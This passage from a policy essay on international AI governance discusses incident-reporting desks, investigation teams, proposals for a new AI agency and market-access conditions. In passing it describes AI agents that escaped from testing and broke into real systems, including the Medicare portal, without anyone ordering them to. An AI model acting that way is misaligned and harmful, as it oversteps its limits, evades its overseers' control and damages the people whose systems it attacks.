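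Governments that want warnings could avoid some of these problems by asking the UN office that keeps the directory of cyber contacts to add AI incidents and test the list regularly. This would need only a resolution, and states that disliked the idea could stay out without stopping the others. Those states would be worse off, and so would everyone else if the absent states included the countries where most agents come from.

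The investigation mechanism is better suited to the period after an emergency than to its first hours. Engineers and forensic specialists from a list nominated in advance could examine an attack at the request of the victim's government, using the victim's own records. Australia could have invited such a team to examine the Medicare portal without the US government's permission. The team could not have obtained OpenAI's logs without help from the company or the US government, so it might have established what happened inside the portal but not why. That would still have been better than learning everything from the developer.

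None of this creates a duty to notify. Governments would need a treaty for that, as they did for nuclear accidents, or national laws that require developers to report to their own government and require that government to pass the reports on. Either the desk or the legal duty could come first. A working desk that takes voluntary reports would give negotiators a tested form and a record of which notices were useful, and a country could start using it years before any treaty took effect.

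Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, favours remedies that need no international body. According to Berliner Zeitung, she told the Bridgetown summit that buyers should be able to switch off a purchased AI system as a condition of sale, and that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a bank. A small state could already write the off switch into its procurement contracts, if suppliers accept it. The switch would stop a model that the government had bought, but not an agent attacking from someone else's servers, which is what happened to Australia.

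### Arguments over an agency

The case for building on existing bodies starts from political obstacles rather than efficiency. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), argue that AI is central to competition between states, that many international institutions already work badly, and that governments disagree about priorities. A new organization would have the same member governments, with the same disagreements. They recommend strengthening the existing bodies and the links between them, which also leaves room to adapt as the technology changes. The UN's inter-agency white paper reaches a similar conclusion from the UN system's own experience with monitoring and accountability.

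This is good advice for standards, assessment and training, where existing bodies already produce something that better coordination could improve. It is less helpful for inspections. Coordinating organizations that have no power to enter a data centre will not give them that power, and a body accustomed to consensus may take as long to acquire it as a new body would take to start. Supporters of this approach could reply that a new body would not get the power either, at least not soon. They are probably right, but then the obstacle is consent, whether the organization is old or new.

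The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI did not recommend an agency at that stage in its 2024 report, in a section headed "An international AI agency?" But it wrote that governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. A sensible reason to wait is that an inspectorate designed in 2024 might have been built around the wrong measure of danger, such as a compute threshold that better algorithms soon made obsolete.

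The Advisory Body did not say how to tell whether its condition had been met. AI agents have since broken into real systems without anyone ordering them to, which seems like movement in that direction, although the damage was limited. If governments wait for something worse, they could then go years without an agency, since even the fast precedent took almost three years from the first talks to a provisional commission. They could shorten that delay by agreeing now on preparations such as the methods, a list of experts and a draft text, and deciding on the agency when they know more.

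Those who want an institution sooner include Støre and the commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. According to PYMNTS, they argue that voluntary commitments are inadequate and that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should act without waiting for the United States or China. They want these countries to pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring incidents, then bring an agreed set of red lines to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. An institution might also make agreement easier by giving governments a trusted place to test proposals. The test-ban commission did this for monitoring technology, but it had a signed treaty to work from.

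Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the US government could act today by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct.

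Spielkamp is right that the longer routes would take years, and governments can enforce their laws in the meantime. But his remedy of enforcing national law has gaps too. Hacking offences usually require intent, which would be hard to prove against an executive whose agents escaped from a test. Enforcement also depends on the country where the developers are based, and a victim elsewhere may have no way to make that country act. National law is the quickest way to discipline companies, but a poor way to warn Kenya about an American agent or give China assurances about an American training run.

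The US government objects to central control as such, and some of the worry is reasonable even for people who do not share its politics. An agency that can stop training runs would be valuable to any government or company that managed to influence it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), add that a central body can be slow and brittle, and that it must choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. They also acknowledge advantages, including political weight and less duplication. These objections count heavily against a single organization for all of AI governance, but much less against a desk that receives incident notices and has no power to give orders.

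### Whether the others can start alone

Neither the United States nor China has signed the Norway–Finland or Paris call, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either had committed to the Bridgetown framework. Any new institution in the next few years may have to start without either country. Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to enter markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. LaForge and Orr likewise want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-deployment tests.

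The chemical weapons treaty suggests that restricting trade with non-members can work, because the prospect of lost exports gave American companies a reason to argue for joining. The EU already sets conditions for selling AI in its market through the AI Act. A larger group of countries would be harder for developers to ignore, and companies might prefer one test accepted in 40 countries to a different test in each.

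The threat of losing market access is weaker for AI than for chemicals. A country that shuts out a leading model also denies it to its own hospitals, programmers and armed forces, while competitors elsewhere keep using it. Open-weight models are even harder to exclude, since anyone can download them and the developer may have no sales in the country to lose. Conditions on market access also apply only to companies. They could get an auditor into OpenAI's testing programme, and perhaps a Chinese developer's if that developer wanted European customers, but they would not show the US or Chinese government what the other was training for its own use.
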